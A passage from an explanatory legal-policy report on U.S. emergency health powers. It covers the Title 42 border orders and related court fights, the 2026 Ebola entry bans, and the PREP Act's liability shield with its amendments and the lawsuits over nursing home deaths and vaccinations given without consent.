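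2. They won on procedure. Agencies normally have to invite public comment before changing a rule. The CDC had skipped this step when it issued the order in 2020, citing the emergency and its talks with Canada and Mexico, and it gave similar reasons for skipping it again. Judge Robert Summerhays did not accept them for the termination. The CDC had had two years to plan, and it had allowed seven weeks before the order would end.

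3. On May 20, three days before the order was due to end, he blocked the termination nationwide, a ruling that The Day's *CDC officials describe intense pressure, job threats from Trump White House* also mentions. The Biden administration appealed but did not ask a higher court to suspend his ruling in the meantime.

4. On November 15, Judge Sullivan ruled for the families again. This time he struck down the whole policy as arbitrary, because the CDC had ignored less restrictive options and the harm to the people expelled. At the government's request, he delayed the effect until December 21.

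5. A group of 19 states then asked to join the case in Washington, arguing that the administration would not defend the policy vigorously. The appeals court said they had waited too long.

6. The states went to the Supreme Court, which voted 5–4 on December 27 to keep the order in force while it considered one question: whether they could join the case. It did not agree to review whether the policy was legal or still necessary.

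Justice Neil Gorsuch, a conservative, dissented, writing that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis" and that courts should not prolong measures designed for one emergency because politicians had failed to deal with another. His argument is hard to disagree with, because the agency responsible for the health judgment had disowned the order almost nine months earlier, and the states defending it were not claiming that it controlled disease.

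The order ended on May 11, 2023, when the COVID-19 public health emergency expired. The CDC had written that end point into the August 2021 version, so no official had to terminate the order and the states had no new decision to challenge. The Supreme Court dismissed the dispute a week later without deciding it.

The CDC could have avoided much of this. Its first order, in March 2020, lasted 30 days. The CDC extended it once for another 30 days, then amended it in May 2020 to continue with no end date, subject to a review every 30 days. If it had kept issuing 30-day orders, it could have ended the policy in 2022 by letting the last one lapse. The states might still have sued, but they would have found it much harder to force the CDC to issue a new emergency order than to stop it from withdrawing an existing one.

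Short orders would not have prevented the original misuse, however. Section 362 requires findings about disease, but it does not require anyone outside HHS to agree with them. Officials who doubted the findings could not stop the director from signing, and Cetron's refusal to sign delayed the order by a few weeks at most. Once in place, the order became useful to people with no interest in its health purpose, including two presidents and more than 20 states.

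### New plans and new orders, 2025–2026

Soon after Trump returned to office, his administration prepared to use section 362 at the Mexican border again. CBS News obtained internal documents describing an order under which CBP would rapidly expel migrants to Mexico, their home countries or other nations willing to take them. CNN reported in February 2025 that the justification would probably be measles and tuberculosis. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) lists the plan only as reported and gives no sign that the CDC issued the order.

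The administration may not have needed a CDC order under Title 42. Trump had already restricted asylum at the southern border under immigration law. An appeals court ruled against those restrictions in April 2026, but the decision had not taken effect when the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *An Overview of Trump 2.0 Policies* described it. Another rule, in force since December 31, 2025, allows officials to deny asylum on public health grounds by treating the risk of disease as a danger to national security. Officials can therefore use part of the Title 42 policy without a CDC order.

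On May 18, 2026, the CDC used section 362 again, this time for Ebola, to bar most foreigners who had been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. Unlike the 2020 order, this one applies to travelers with valid visas and depends on where they have been, which is much closer to what Congress had in mind in 1893. The outbreak was also serious and mostly confined to one region. By July 12, Congo had confirmed 1,873 cases and 672 deaths, according to the Federal Register's *Order Under Sections 362 and 365 of the Public Health Service Act* (2026), and the strain had no approved vaccine.

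The May 18 order exempted permanent residents, as in 2020. Four days later, the CDC removed the exemption through another interim rule issued without prior public comment. In *Control of Communicable Diseases; Foreign Quarantine* (2026), the CDC argued that its capacity to quarantine and monitor travelers was limited and should be reserved for citizens. That argument is reasonable in a large outbreak. Its other argument, that permanent residents often have closer ties abroad and so suffer less from exclusion, is weak for someone whose home, job and children are in the United States. The CDC also acknowledged that people with Ebola do not spread it until they have symptoms, which makes home monitoring more practical than it was for COVID-19.

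Citizens remained exempt from the section 362 orders because they have a constitutional right to enter the country, but in practice many could not return. From July, the government used a separate power to keep people, including citizens, who had recently been in Congo off flights to the United States, and seven American aid workers went into quarantine at a U.S. facility in Kenya, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CDC order under Title 42 imposes entry restrictions on certain noncitizens* (2026).

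Each Ebola order lasts 30 days, and the CDC has invited comments only after the orders took effect. In July it answered five comments and changed nothing. It declined to assess Uganda separately, and in November it kept Uganda on the list because of the risk of new cases from Congo, even though it said Uganda had contained its outbreak. IANS's *US extends health entry rule for green-card holders* (2026) reported that the CDC also rejected individual assessments of travelers as too demanding for its staff.

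In late November the CDC extended the rule on permanent residents to May 25, 2027, according to the Hindustan Times' *US extends public health rule allowing entry restrictions on green card holders* (2026). The CDC has said it wants to make the rule permanent so it can include permanent residents in orders about other diseases. It must still renew the travel ban every month, and the latest order, from November 10, expires on December 10, 2026.

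## The PREP Act's liability shield and its expansion, 2005–2024

The PREP Act lets the health secretary protect companies and health workers from lawsuits over emergency medical products. It also bars courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions to grant that protection, whereas judges repeatedly reviewed the CDC's border orders. Between April 2020 and December 2024, Health Secretary Azar and his successors amended the COVID-19 declaration twelve times, nearly always to widen or prolong the protection.

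### Why Congress passed the act

A company that makes a vaccine in an emergency has less time than usual to test it and may have to supply it to most of the population, so even rare injuries can lead to many lawsuits. In 1976 manufacturers would not supply a swine flu vaccine until Congress made the federal government the defendant in injury suits. The PREP Act, which Congress passed in December 2005 as part of a larger spending law, sets the liability rules before an emergency begins. It blocks most suits, including those against the federal government, and leaves injured people to apply to a compensation fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP).

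Congress judged that immunity was necessary to develop and deploy potentially life-saving products efficiently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022). The act calls these products countermeasures.

Health secretaries first used the act for influenza. A January 2007 declaration covered vaccines against H5N1 bird flu. A later Federal Register notice lists four amendments to it by September 2009, which added vaccines for other strains, among other changes. Declarations could also outlast the emergencies that prompted them. In December 2022, HHS amended a 2016 declaration on Zika vaccines, years after the Zika emergency ended.

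### How the secretary grants immunity

The secretary can issue a PREP Act declaration when there is only a credible risk of a public health emergency, and does not need to declare an emergency under section 319 first. In the declaration, the secretary recommends certain countermeasures and specifies the disease, population, area and time period for which immunity applies. The secretary can also limit immunity to products obtained in a particular way, such as through a federal contract.

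Under the U.S. Code, the secretary must consider "the desirability of encouraging" the product's development, sale and use. The secretary does not have to find that the fear of lawsuits is deterring anyone, or weigh what injured people will lose. The act sets no maximum length for a declaration. The secretary must report the reasons for a declaration or amendment to Congress within 30 days of issuing it, but Congress does not vote on the declaration or amendment.

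Immunity depends on four conditions:

1. The defendant is a covered person. This includes manufacturers and their suppliers, distributors, "program planners" who run or advise on a program for providing countermeasures, and "qualified persons" who prescribe or give them. It also includes their employees and the United States itself.
2. The claim is for a loss. Losses include death, injury, fear of injury, damage to property and interruption of business. Because the act covers "all claims for loss", immunity extends to claims for breach of contract as well as for injury, according to the American Health Law Association's *Expansion of the PREP Act Over the Past Year*.
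3. The loss has a causal relationship with someone's use of the countermeasure. The connection can run through its design, manufacture, marketing or distribution.
4. The product is a covered countermeasure. Usually this means that the FDA has approved it, authorized it for emergency use or allowed researchers to test it on people.

According to a declaration published in the Federal Register (2026), the act blocks, for example, claims that a manufacturer was negligent in creating a vaccine or that a health worker negligently prescribed the wrong dose. Manufacturers and distributors keep their immunity even if the product reaches someone outside the declared population or area, but health workers and program planners keep theirs in that case only if they could reasonably have believed that the declaration covered that person.

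### Suing for willful misconduct

The one exception to the liability shield is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The injured person must prove that the defendant intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. Recklessness is not enough. The proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

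An injured person must apply to CICP before suing and cannot sue after accepting its compensation. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can hear the case, and a panel of three judges first decides whether to dismiss it. The plaintiff must swear to the complaint and attach medical records and a statement from a doctor who did not treat the injured person. The plaintiff cannot demand the defendant's documents until the court has ruled on any motion to dismiss. This is a serious obstacle because the best evidence of a company's intentions is likely to be in its own files.

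Health workers and program planners have a complete defense if they followed the secretary's guidance and reported the injury to health authorities within seven days of learning about it. Manufacturers and distributors have a stronger defense. Any of their conduct that federal drug law regulates counts as willful misconduct only if the government has brought an enforcement action that ended in a penalty, so a patient generally cannot win against a vaccine maker unless federal officials have acted first. Congress also told the secretary to narrow the definition of willful misconduct further by regulation, but gave the secretary no power to broaden it.

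### Judicial review and state law

The PREP Act bars federal and state courts from reviewing "any action by the Secretary" in issuing or amending a declaration. That leaves little room for challenges like those that Florida and the migrant families brought against the CDC, in which judges asked whether an order was lawful or reasonable. Judges hearing injury lawsuits can still decide whether the immunity applies, and they have disagreed about that.

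The act also contains a preemption clause. While a declaration is in force, a state cannot apply a rule about a covered countermeasure that is "different from, or is in conflict with" a requirement under the act. The obvious purpose is to stop states from allowing lawsuits that Congress has barred. In 2020 HHS began using the clause to change who could give vaccines and tests.

### Twelve amendments

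Azar's declaration of March 10, 2020, covered COVID-19 products that were connected to a federal agreement or were part of a public authority's emergency response. The secretary can amend any part of a declaration by publishing a notice. The table draws on the history in HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) and on the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* (2025).

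| Amendment | Date | Main change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 10, 2020 | Added approved respirators, such as N95 masks | Congress had made them eligible in March |
| 2 | June 4, 2020 | Added products that limit the harm COVID-19 might cause | To match the act's own definition |
| 3 | August 19, 2020 | Let pharmacists give routine vaccines to children aged 3 to 18 | Falling childhood vaccination |
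| 4 | December 3, 2020 | Added private distribution, telehealth across state lines and some decisions not to give a product | A uniform national response |
| 5 | February 2, 2021 | Let health workers give COVID-19 vaccines outside their home state, and let doctors and nurses with recently lapsed licenses do so | More vaccinators |
| 6 | February 16, 2021 | Added federal employees, contractors, volunteers and service members | More vaccinators |
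| 7 | March 11, 2021 | Added dentists, veterinarians, paramedics, students and others | More vaccinators |
| 8 | August 4, 2021 | Let pharmacy interns and technicians give flu vaccines to adults | More people to give flu shots |
| 9 | September 14, 2021 | Let pharmacy staff give COVID-19 treatments | More providers of treatment |
| 10 | January 7, 2022 | Let pharmacists and interns give flu vaccines outside their home state | More people to give flu shots |
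| 11 | May 9, 2023 | Kept much of the shield through 2024 | The section 319 emergency was ending |
| 12 | December 11, 2024 | Extended that protection through 2029 | A continuing risk of a new emergency |

### Children's vaccines at the pharmacy

Azar's third amendment responded to a drop in routine childhood vaccination during the pandemic. Some states kept pharmacists from vaccinating children. Florida let them vaccinate only adults, and North Carolina generally let them vaccinate only adults who had a prescription.

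The PREP Act covers products used against the threat that a declaration identifies, so a declaration limited to COVID-19 would not cover a measles vaccine. Azar therefore expanded the declaration's definition of the threat to include other diseases that might spread because fewer children were getting vaccinated, which made routine childhood vaccines covered countermeasures. He then named pharmacists as qualified persons under a clause that lets the secretary add categories of people whom state law does not authorize to administer a countermeasure.

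Pharmacists needed a current CPR certificate. They also needed the vaccination training their state required, or at least 20 hours of approved training if the state had no requirement. They had to report the vaccinations to state registries and tell families why children should still see a pediatrician.

This was sensible health policy, but the same legal basis could cover much more. A pandemic disrupts almost all medical care, so a secretary could also extend the shield to blood pressure drugs for patients who missed appointments during a lockdown, because those drugs too limit harm that the pandemic might otherwise cause.

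The liability shield for pharmacists giving most routine childhood vaccines generally ended in May 2023, when the secretary let it lapse. Their protection for giving COVID-19 and flu vaccines to children continues through 2029.

### The Justice Department's opinion on licensing

Immunity from lawsuits does not stop a state licensing board from disciplining a pharmacist who breaks state law, so HHS also needed the preemption clause. In May 2020 it asked the Justice Department whether a declaration could override state rules that kept pharmacists from giving COVID-19 tests, and the department's lawyers advised that it could. The Justice Department's *Preemption of State and Local Requirements Under a PREP Act Declaration* (2021) put that advice in writing and extended it to COVID-19 vaccines. It was dated January 19, the day before Trump left office.

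The clause displaces state rules that differ from a "requirement" under the act, but a declaration normally only recommends that people use countermeasures. It doesn't require a pharmacist to do anything. The lawyers conceded that Congress "perhaps could have chosen a better word", but argued that the declaration's conditions are requirements in one sense, since a pharmacist must meet them to claim the immunity. They also pointed out that Congress let the secretary name qualified persons whom state law does not authorize, and thought this showed that a declaration could authorize those people to act.

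The Justice Department's reading is probably better, because the preemption clause specifically mentions rules about "administration by qualified persons". A state could still argue that Congress meant something narrower, such as protecting unlicensed volunteers from lawsuits while leaving the state to decide whether they could work. The department's reading gives the secretary a power that the declarations of early 2020 did not, since even the section 1135 waivers left licensing to the states.

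The opinion does not bind the courts, but Biden's officials relied on the same reading of the act to bring in vaccinators from other states and professions. Declarations now describe themselves as a "requirement", an attempt to settle the difficulty by assertion. Although the act is mainly about liability, Health Secretary Xavier Becerra claimed broad power under it in the December 2024 version, writing that "Congress delegated to me the authority to strike the appropriate federal-state balance".

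### When withholding a product counts as using it

The PREP Act protects people from claims over the "administration to or the use by an individual" of a countermeasure. During 2020 many families sued nursing homes for failing to use countermeasures, claiming that relatives had caught COVID-19 because staff lacked masks and gloves or did not use them properly.

Azar addressed part of this with an example in the fourth amendment. A health worker has one dose of vaccine, and two people ask for it. The worker gives it to the more vulnerable person, and the other then gets sick. Azar reasoned that the refusal relates to giving the vaccine, because the more vulnerable person could get the dose only if the other did not. When supplies are short, the shield can therefore protect a decision not to give someone a countermeasure.

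The example is convincing, because without that protection everyone lower on the list could sue a clinic that followed official priorities. But few of the nursing home cases were like it. In HHS's *Advisory Opinion 21-01 on the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2021), the department's general counsel, Robert Charrow, argued that the act could also cover other conscious decisions not to use a countermeasure. A facility that failed to buy any protective equipment might fall outside the act if it had never really made a decision.

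Charrow's distinction could awkwardly give a nursing home that decided against buying masks a better claim to immunity than one that forgot to buy them. The deliberate decision might count as willful misconduct, but it rarely would if the home was only trying to save money.

The HHS general counsel issued six advisory opinions on the act in 2020 and early 2021. The first argued that people could have immunity even if they reasonably but wrongly believed that they or their product qualified. The fourth stated that "any individual or organization can potentially be a program planner", including schools, businesses and religious groups, as Law360 reported. *Two New HHS Advisory Opinions Dramatically Illuminate the Wide Scope*, published on Mondaq, noted that the October 2020 opinions broke with how courts were then reading the act.

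Advisory opinions do not have the force of law, but the declaration's fourth amendment incorporated them and required the declaration to be interpreted in line with them. Azar thus put his own lawyer's reading of the statute into a document that courts cannot review. Judges in individual lawsuits had to decide how much weight to give that reading.

### Extending the shield to 2029

The original declaration protected some products until October 2024, with another year for companies to wind down, so the Congressional Research Service (2022) gave October 1, 2025, as the latest end date. But much of the protection for products not connected to a federal agreement applied only while an emergency declaration was in force. That protection would have ended with the section 319 emergency on May 11, 2023, except where another federal, state or local emergency was still in effect.

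Two days before that date, Becerra issued the eleventh amendment. He could no longer base the shield on a current emergency, so he found a "credible risk" that COVID-19 would cause another one. HHS's *Eleventh Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2023) gives several reasons for continuing the shield, including to calm worries about liability among companies still supplying products under emergency authorizations, to let people keep getting vaccines and tests at pharmacies, and to keep people injured by COVID-19 vaccines eligible for CICP.

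The twelfth amendment took effect on January 1, 2025, and set the current end date of December 31, 2029. Companies then have another 12 months of protection while they dispose of their remaining stock. Products that the government obtained for its national stockpile during the declaration stay covered until someone uses them.

Preparing for another dangerous variant was reasonable, but the finding doesn't indicate when the shield should end. COVID-19 will probably circulate for decades, and at any point a secretary could find a credible risk that it will get worse. The secretary must renew a section 319 determination every 90 days, but Becerra extended the shield by five years with a single signature, six weeks before the Biden administration left office.

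The extension also treats similar products differently. Through 2029, it covers approved COVID-19 vaccines and tests, as well as drugs with emergency authorization, whether or not they are connected to a federal agreement. A fully approved COVID-19 drug generally needs a federal agreement or a current emergency declaration for coverage, so approval can leave a drug with less protection than it had under emergency authorization.

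### The case for the shield

The main argument for immunity is that companies might otherwise refuse to supply products. The 1976 refusal is good evidence that this can happen. The experience of 2020 is less informative because Azar issued his declaration long before any COVID-19 vaccine was ready, so nobody can observe what companies would have done without the declaration.

The argument for the liability shield is strongest for an unproven product with few buyers. In May 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary, issued a PREP Act declaration for Andes virus, a hantavirus that had killed three people linked to the cruise ship Hondius. KFF Health News' *US Will Shield Drugmakers Who Make Hantavirus Treatment* (2026) cites an Axios report that he was offering the shield as an incentive to develop favipiravir, an experimental antiviral, as a treatment. A company could expect to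 earn little from treating the 18 passengers the United States had brought home from the ship, and one lawsuit could cost it far more.

By 2024, companies selling approved COVID-19 vaccines had regular customers and several years of safety data. Fear of lawsuits may still have influenced them, but Becerra presented no evidence in the twelfth amendment that any manufacturer would have stopped production without the extension.

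Official advice about COVID-19 changed often and differed from place to place, so people trying to follow it could not be sure a court would later consider them careful. HHS also argued in its fourth advisory opinion that this uncertainty could hinder efforts to fight the disease and keep schools, transportation and businesses running. A business can act sooner if it does not have to ask a lawyer about each new piece of guidance first. This argument supports a clear rule, but a rule under which "any individual or organization" could "potentially" qualify is not very clear.

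There is better evidence that pharmacies widened access. HHS reported that most Americans who got COVID-19 vaccines and tests got them at a pharmacy, and that in 2022 nearly 90 percent of the population lived within five miles of one. These figures show how useful pharmacists were, but not how much of their work depended on the shield. Even Florida and North Carolina already let pharmacists give adults some vaccines. The federal override probably mattered most for children and in places that were short of other vaccinators.

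### The case against widening it by notice

Together, the amendments turned liability protection for emergency COVID-19 products into national rules on who can give a flu shot, though most of them were defensible individually. No legislature voted on that change, and the people who lost the right to sue had no way to contest it.

Several features of the act favor broad immunity. The secretary must consider the benefits of encouraging a product but need not consider injured patients. The secretary cannot amend a declaration to remove immunity retroactively, but Azar made the original declaration retroactive by five weeks. The United States is also a covered person, so the shield protects the secretary's own department, though the government has other protections against lawsuits.

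In March 2020, Congress amended the PREP Act twice in nine days to cover respirators. HHS could still fairly argue that Congress is too slow to update a list of products and vaccinators during a pandemic. Congress might have taken longer to add pharmacists, because the doctors' groups and state officials who oppose such changes would have had time to lobby. An official who can act without hearing from them is faster but more likely to miss a good objection.

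A time limit would address some of these concerns without slowing the initial response. The secretary could widen the shield immediately, but the change would lapse after, say, a year unless Congress approved it. Under that rule, HHS would have had to persuade Congress to keep the flu vaccine rules and the post-emergency extensions.

### Kennedy's changes in 2026

Kennedy's declaration for Andes virus was far narrower than the one for COVID-19. It applied only to people who might have been exposed on the Hondius and their close contacts, required that treatment be voluntary, and ended on July 18, 2026, with one more month to wind down. The act had always allowed secretaries to set such limits but did not require them. Some supporters of Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement criticized him for using the PREP Act at all.

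On June 29, 2026, Kennedy decided to end the declarations that let the FDA authorize COVID-19 products for emergency use. According to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026), the declarations end on December 26, 2026, for tests and other devices and on June 29, 2027, for drugs and vaccines. HHS said it was ending them because approved treatments were now widely available. In a statement quoted by Respiratory Therapy, Kennedy said the decision would reinforce public confidence that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted".

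Kennedy's decision to end the COVID EUA declarations did not end the PREP Act declaration, as *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains* (Kyrylenko, 2026) pointed out in the conservative magazine The New American. Kennedy could have ended the shield for future uses with another notice.

His decision may still shrink the shield. A COVID-19 drug now under emergency authorization will need ordinary approval to stay on the market after June 2027. Under the twelfth amendment's wording, its maker would then lose the shield for sales unconnected to a federal agreement, unless another emergency declaration applied. Makers of approved vaccines and tests would keep it through 2029.

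## Lawsuits testing the PREP Act shield, 2020–2026

Under the PREP Act, judges had to decide whom the shield protected, and families of nursing home residents brought many of the lawsuits.

### Moving the cases to federal court

Joseph Maglioli, Dale Petry, Wanda Kaegi and Stephen Blaine lived in two New Jersey nursing homes and died of COVID-19. Their estates sued the homes for negligence in state court. They alleged that the homes failed to provide protective equipment, were slow to diagnose and treat the disease, and let in visitors and employees without taking their temperatures or requiring masks. Families across the country made similar claims.

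The nursing homes usually responded by moving, or "removing", the case to federal court. According to HHS's January 2021 advisory opinion, a federal judge who agreed that the PREP Act had replaced the family's claim would usually have to dismiss it, because the family had either made no claim that federal law allows or had not first applied to the compensation fund.

A defendant generally can't remove a case just because federal law gives it a defense. Unless the two sides come from different states, the plaintiff's own claim has to be federal, and these families relied only on state law. The homes tried three ways around that rule:

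1. Complete preemption. Congress occasionally replaces a whole type of state claim with a federal one, and judges then treat the claim as federal whatever the plaintiff calls it. The Supreme Court has recognized only three statutes that do this, covering employee benefits, union contracts and interest charged by national banks. Ordinary preemption is only a defense, which a state judge can consider.
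2. Federal officers. Someone who was helping a federal officer carry out the government's work can move a suit over that work to federal court. The homes argued that federal agencies had enlisted them against the virus.
3. A substantial federal issue. A few state claims depend so heavily on a question of federal law that a federal court can hear them.

HHS backed the first and third arguments. Its general counsel wrote that the PREP Act was a complete preemption statute because it left people with only federal remedies. A month later, HHS asserted in the fifth amendment to its COVID-19 declaration that the act's "plain language" made this clear. After about a year of litigation, the American Health Law Association noted that most judges who had considered the question disagreed.

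The federal-officer argument also gave nursing homes a way to appeal. Ordinarily nobody can appeal a federal judge's decision to send a case back to state court. But if the defendant has cited the federal-officer law, an appeals court can review the whole decision, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2021. A nursing home that lost on all three of its arguments could therefore appeal on all of them.

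### Why the appeals courts sent them back

The Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule. In *Estate of Joseph Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings, LLC* (2021), three judges unanimously returned the New Jersey cases to state court, writing that "there is no COVID-19 exception to federalism".

The judges agreed with the homes that the PREP Act creates an "exclusive Federal cause of action", so a claim that fits it belongs in federal court. But that action covers only willful misconduct, and the estates had alleged negligence. In requesting punitive damages, the estates did call the homes' conduct "grossly reckless, willful, and wanton", but the judges treated this as standard language, not as a claim that the homes had set out to achieve a wrongful purpose.

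The homes also argued that the compensation fund replaced negligence suits. The judges replied that a fund run by an agency does not give anyone a claim to bring in court, and that no appeals court had found complete preemption on that basis. They contrasted the PREP Act with the law Congress passed after September 11, which created a compensation fund and a federal claim for "damages arising out of" the attacks, broad enough to replace many kinds of state lawsuit.

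The federal-officer argument also failed. The agency documents that the homes called directives were mostly recommendations, and following detailed rules does not make a company part of the government. The homes pointed out that a federal agency had listed their workers as critical infrastructure, but that list was broad enough to include clergy, plumbers and dry cleaners.

The judges gave no weight to HHS's views on jurisdiction. Azar had claimed authority over the federal-state balance, as Becerra would in 2024. They said the clause Azar cited only stops courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions.

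The Ninth Circuit's *Saldana v. Glenhaven Healthcare* (2022) reached the same result for the family of Ricardo Saldana, who died in a California nursing home in April 2020. The court found that Congress had neither meant to displace the family's state claims for elder abuse, negligence and wrongful death nor provided a substitute for them. The Fifth Circuit followed a few weeks later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Third Court Rejects Federal Forum for Covid-19 Death Suits*. By late 2024, at least eight of the thirteen federal appeals courts had sent such cases back to state court.

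The Third and Ninth Circuits disagreed about claims of willful misconduct, which the Saldanas also alleged under California law. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, such a claim would go to federal court if it met the PREP Act's definition. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the act might block the claim but returned it to state court with the others, because one blocked claim does not make the PREP Act "a complete preemption statute".

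The Supreme Court declined to hear the Saldana case on November 21, 2022 (Nixon Peabody, *SCOTUS rejects nursing home PREP Act immunity case*, 2022). Zarmi (2024), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Court to reconsider on behalf of another California home. He warned that fifty state court systems could interpret the act in fifty ways, and that facilities might shut down in the next pandemic to avoid liability. The first concern is reasonable, though state judges often interpret federal law and the Supreme Court can review their decisions. The second is harder to believe for nursing homes, because their residents have nowhere else to go. In March 2025 the Court declined to hear an appeal from another California operator, which families had sued over the deaths of 15 residents (Law360, *High Court Won’t Review COVID Deaths Suit Against Nursing Home Operators*, 2025).

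### Whether neglect counts as "use"

A ruling that a case belongs in state court does not settle whether the nursing home is immune, and the Third Circuit explicitly left that question to the New Jersey judges. The shield covers losses "relating to" the use of a countermeasure, but most of these families were complaining that the homes had not used one.

A New York trial judge had faced the question in 2014, in a case from the swine flu pandemic. A hospital was giving scarce vaccine first to children, pregnant women and its own staff, as health officials had advised. A man outside those groups did not get a dose and died after surgery and exposure to the virus. The judge held that the PREP Act did not protect the hospital from his widow's suit because the act covered only actual use of the vaccine. HHS's *Advisory Opinion 20-04 on the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2020)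 said that "the court was wrong", since running a vaccination program includes deciding who goes first. HHS had the better argument, for the same reason as in Azar's example of the single dose.

The nursing home cases usually involved neglect rather than rationing, and in those the federal appeals courts sided with the families. The Eleventh Circuit discussed the issue most fully in *Schleider v. GVDB Operations, LLC* (2024). Sara Schleider caught COVID-19 in a Florida assisted living facility around May 2020 and died soon after. Her estate alleged that the facility had provided no appropriate countermeasures. A state agency had separately accused the operator of ignoring CDC guidelines and acting too slowly after the first cases in its memory care unit. The judges reasoned that if the facility had used no countermeasure, its use of one could not have caused her death. They cited similar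 rulings from the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits.

But the Eleventh Circuit denied immunity only "at this stage", when judges assume the complaint's allegations are true. Few facilities did nothing at all. Once the evidence shows that a home handed out some masks or ran some tests, the home can claim immunity by arguing that the death relates to how it used them. HHS's lawyers had predicted that plaintiffs would become "more adept at fashioning their pleadings", and the Schleider complaint is a good example, since the estate had good reason to describe the failure as total.

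The distinction also means a home that used masks badly could have a stronger defense than one that used none. That is hard on the families, but it fits the act's purpose of encouraging people to use these products. According to Law360's *Howard Schleider, et al v. GVDB Operations, LLC, et al*, the ruling treats following federal guidelines differently from ignoring them. The Petrie-Flom Center (2021), a health law center at Harvard, had similarly distinguished injuries caused by a vaccine or defective equipment from infections that spread because nobody took precautions.

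HHS tried to illustrate its rules on tests and masks with two hypothetical cases, but the difference between them is hard to see without legal training. In the first, a university tests students as often as local officials recommend, but less often than state or federal officials do. A student who catches COVID-19 cannot sue, because no official's guidance outranked the others and the university followed one of them. In the second, a grocery store follows the CDC's advice on masks but not the county's stricter advice. A customer who gets sick can sue, because the CDC had also told stores to follow local guidance.

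### Children vaccinated without consent

The shield was much stronger when someone did give a vaccine, even without consent. In 2012 a New York appeals court held that the PREP Act protected a nurse who mistakenly vaccinated a kindergartner without a parent's consent, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Who Says There is Immunity for Compelling COVID Vaccination?*.

The Vermont Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Politella v. Windham Southeast School District* (2024), holding that the school district and the state were immune. Valley News reported that workers at a school clinic in Brattleboro in November 2021 mixed up name tags and gave a COVID-19 shot to a six-year-old whose parents had refused it. Constitutional scholar Rod Smolla explained in ABC News' *Vermont ruling does not say schools can vaccinate children without parental consent* that the court had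 only blocked state lawsuits over mistakes, although social media users claimed that schools could now vaccinate any child without permission. The parents dispute that the vaccination was a simple mistake, and their lawyer, Klar (2024), told the U.S. Supreme Court in *Politella Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that the boy had refused the shot himself.

In March 2025, Maine's highest court also upheld immunity for medical providers who vaccinated a child at a school clinic without parental consent, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Hogan v. Lincoln Medical Partners* (2025). That family also asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear its case. The *Brief in Opposition* (2025) argued that the state courts did not really conflict and that the "fleeting nature of the PREP Act" made review unnecessary. The second argument is weak, since the COVID-19 declaration runs through 2029 and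 the health secretary can extend it again.

A North Carolina family alleged that a clinic at a school gave 14-year-old Tanner Smith a COVID-19 vaccine without consent. After COVID-19 spread through his high school football team in 2021, the school suspended the team's activities. Smith went to the clinic without a signed consent form and told workers he did not want a vaccine. When the clinic could not reach his mother, Emily Happel, one worker allegedly told another to "give it to him anyway", according to ABC News' *North Carolina justices decide family can sue over unwanted COVID-19 shot*. The family sued the school board and the medical society that helped run the clinic for battery and for violating their rights under the state constitution.

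In *Happel v. Guilford Cnty. Bd. of Educ*, a unanimous North Carolina Court of Appeals held that the PREP Act blocked a family's entire suit over a boy's vaccination. The North Carolina Supreme Court partly reversed that ruling on March 21, 2025, in *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education* (2025). It kept the battery claim blocked but let the family pursue the constitutional claims, which concern a parent's right to control her child's upbringing and the boy's right to refuse treatment. The five Republican justices formed the majority and the two Democrats dissented (Kokai, 2025, *Forced vaccination case divides top NC court on basic rights*).

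The majority read "claims for loss" as covering ordinary injury claims but not violations of a state constitution. The act's list of losses, which consists of harms such as death, physical or emotional injury, and property damage, gives this reading some support. The dissenters made a strong counterargument that Congress wrote "all claims for loss" under federal and state law, and that federal law overrides state constitutions as well as state statutes. The ruling is narrow. McConnell (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, described it as an exception for constitutional claims against government actors, so it would not help a patient vaccinated without consent at a private pharmacy.

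The majority may have strained the text because the family would otherwise have had no remedy. The act allows a suit for willful misconduct only after death or serious physical injury, and its compensation fund has the same threshold. So if a worker deliberately injected someone who had refused, and the person stayed healthy, the act would offer no remedy. Justice Phil Berger Jr. raised this problem in a separate opinion, quoted in Carolina Journal's *Split NC Supreme Court permits teen’s forced COVID vaccination suit*. He asked whether immunity should depend on "a lawful administration of a covered countermeasure". Congress could add that condition and still protect clinics from suits over honest mistakes by denying immunity only to people who knew that the patient or parent had refused.

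### State immunity laws for nursing homes

Nursing homes that failed to keep these lawsuits in federal court could still be protected under state law. Many states shielded health care providers in 2020 through new laws or governors' orders. New Jersey passed such a law that April, with an exception for gross negligence, so the Maglioli estates' win in the Third Circuit did not guarantee them a trial on ordinary negligence.

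New York's law, which took effect the same month, was among the broadest. It protected hospitals and nursing homes from suits over care affected by the pandemic, even for patients without COVID-19. It made exceptions for gross negligence and recklessness, but decisions resulting from a shortage of staff or supplies did not count as either. In August 2020 the legislature narrowed the law to the diagnosis and treatment of COVID-19 patients. In January 2021 Attorney General Letitia James recommended ending the immunity, warning that it could protect nursing homes that had put money ahead of residents' safety. New York repealed the law that April. State appeals courts later held that the repeal was not retroactive, so it did little for families whose relatives had died in the first wave.

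It is difficult to establish whether immunity made nursing homes less careful. States adopted immunity measures within weeks of one another, just as federal officials restricted family visits and suspended routine inspections. Any of these changes could have affected care, and outbreaks left homes short of staff. The case for immunity was strongest in those first weeks, when homes could not buy enough masks or tests at any price. By winter, supplies had improved, and immunity was protecting more decisions that managers could have made differently.

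### What the wording cost

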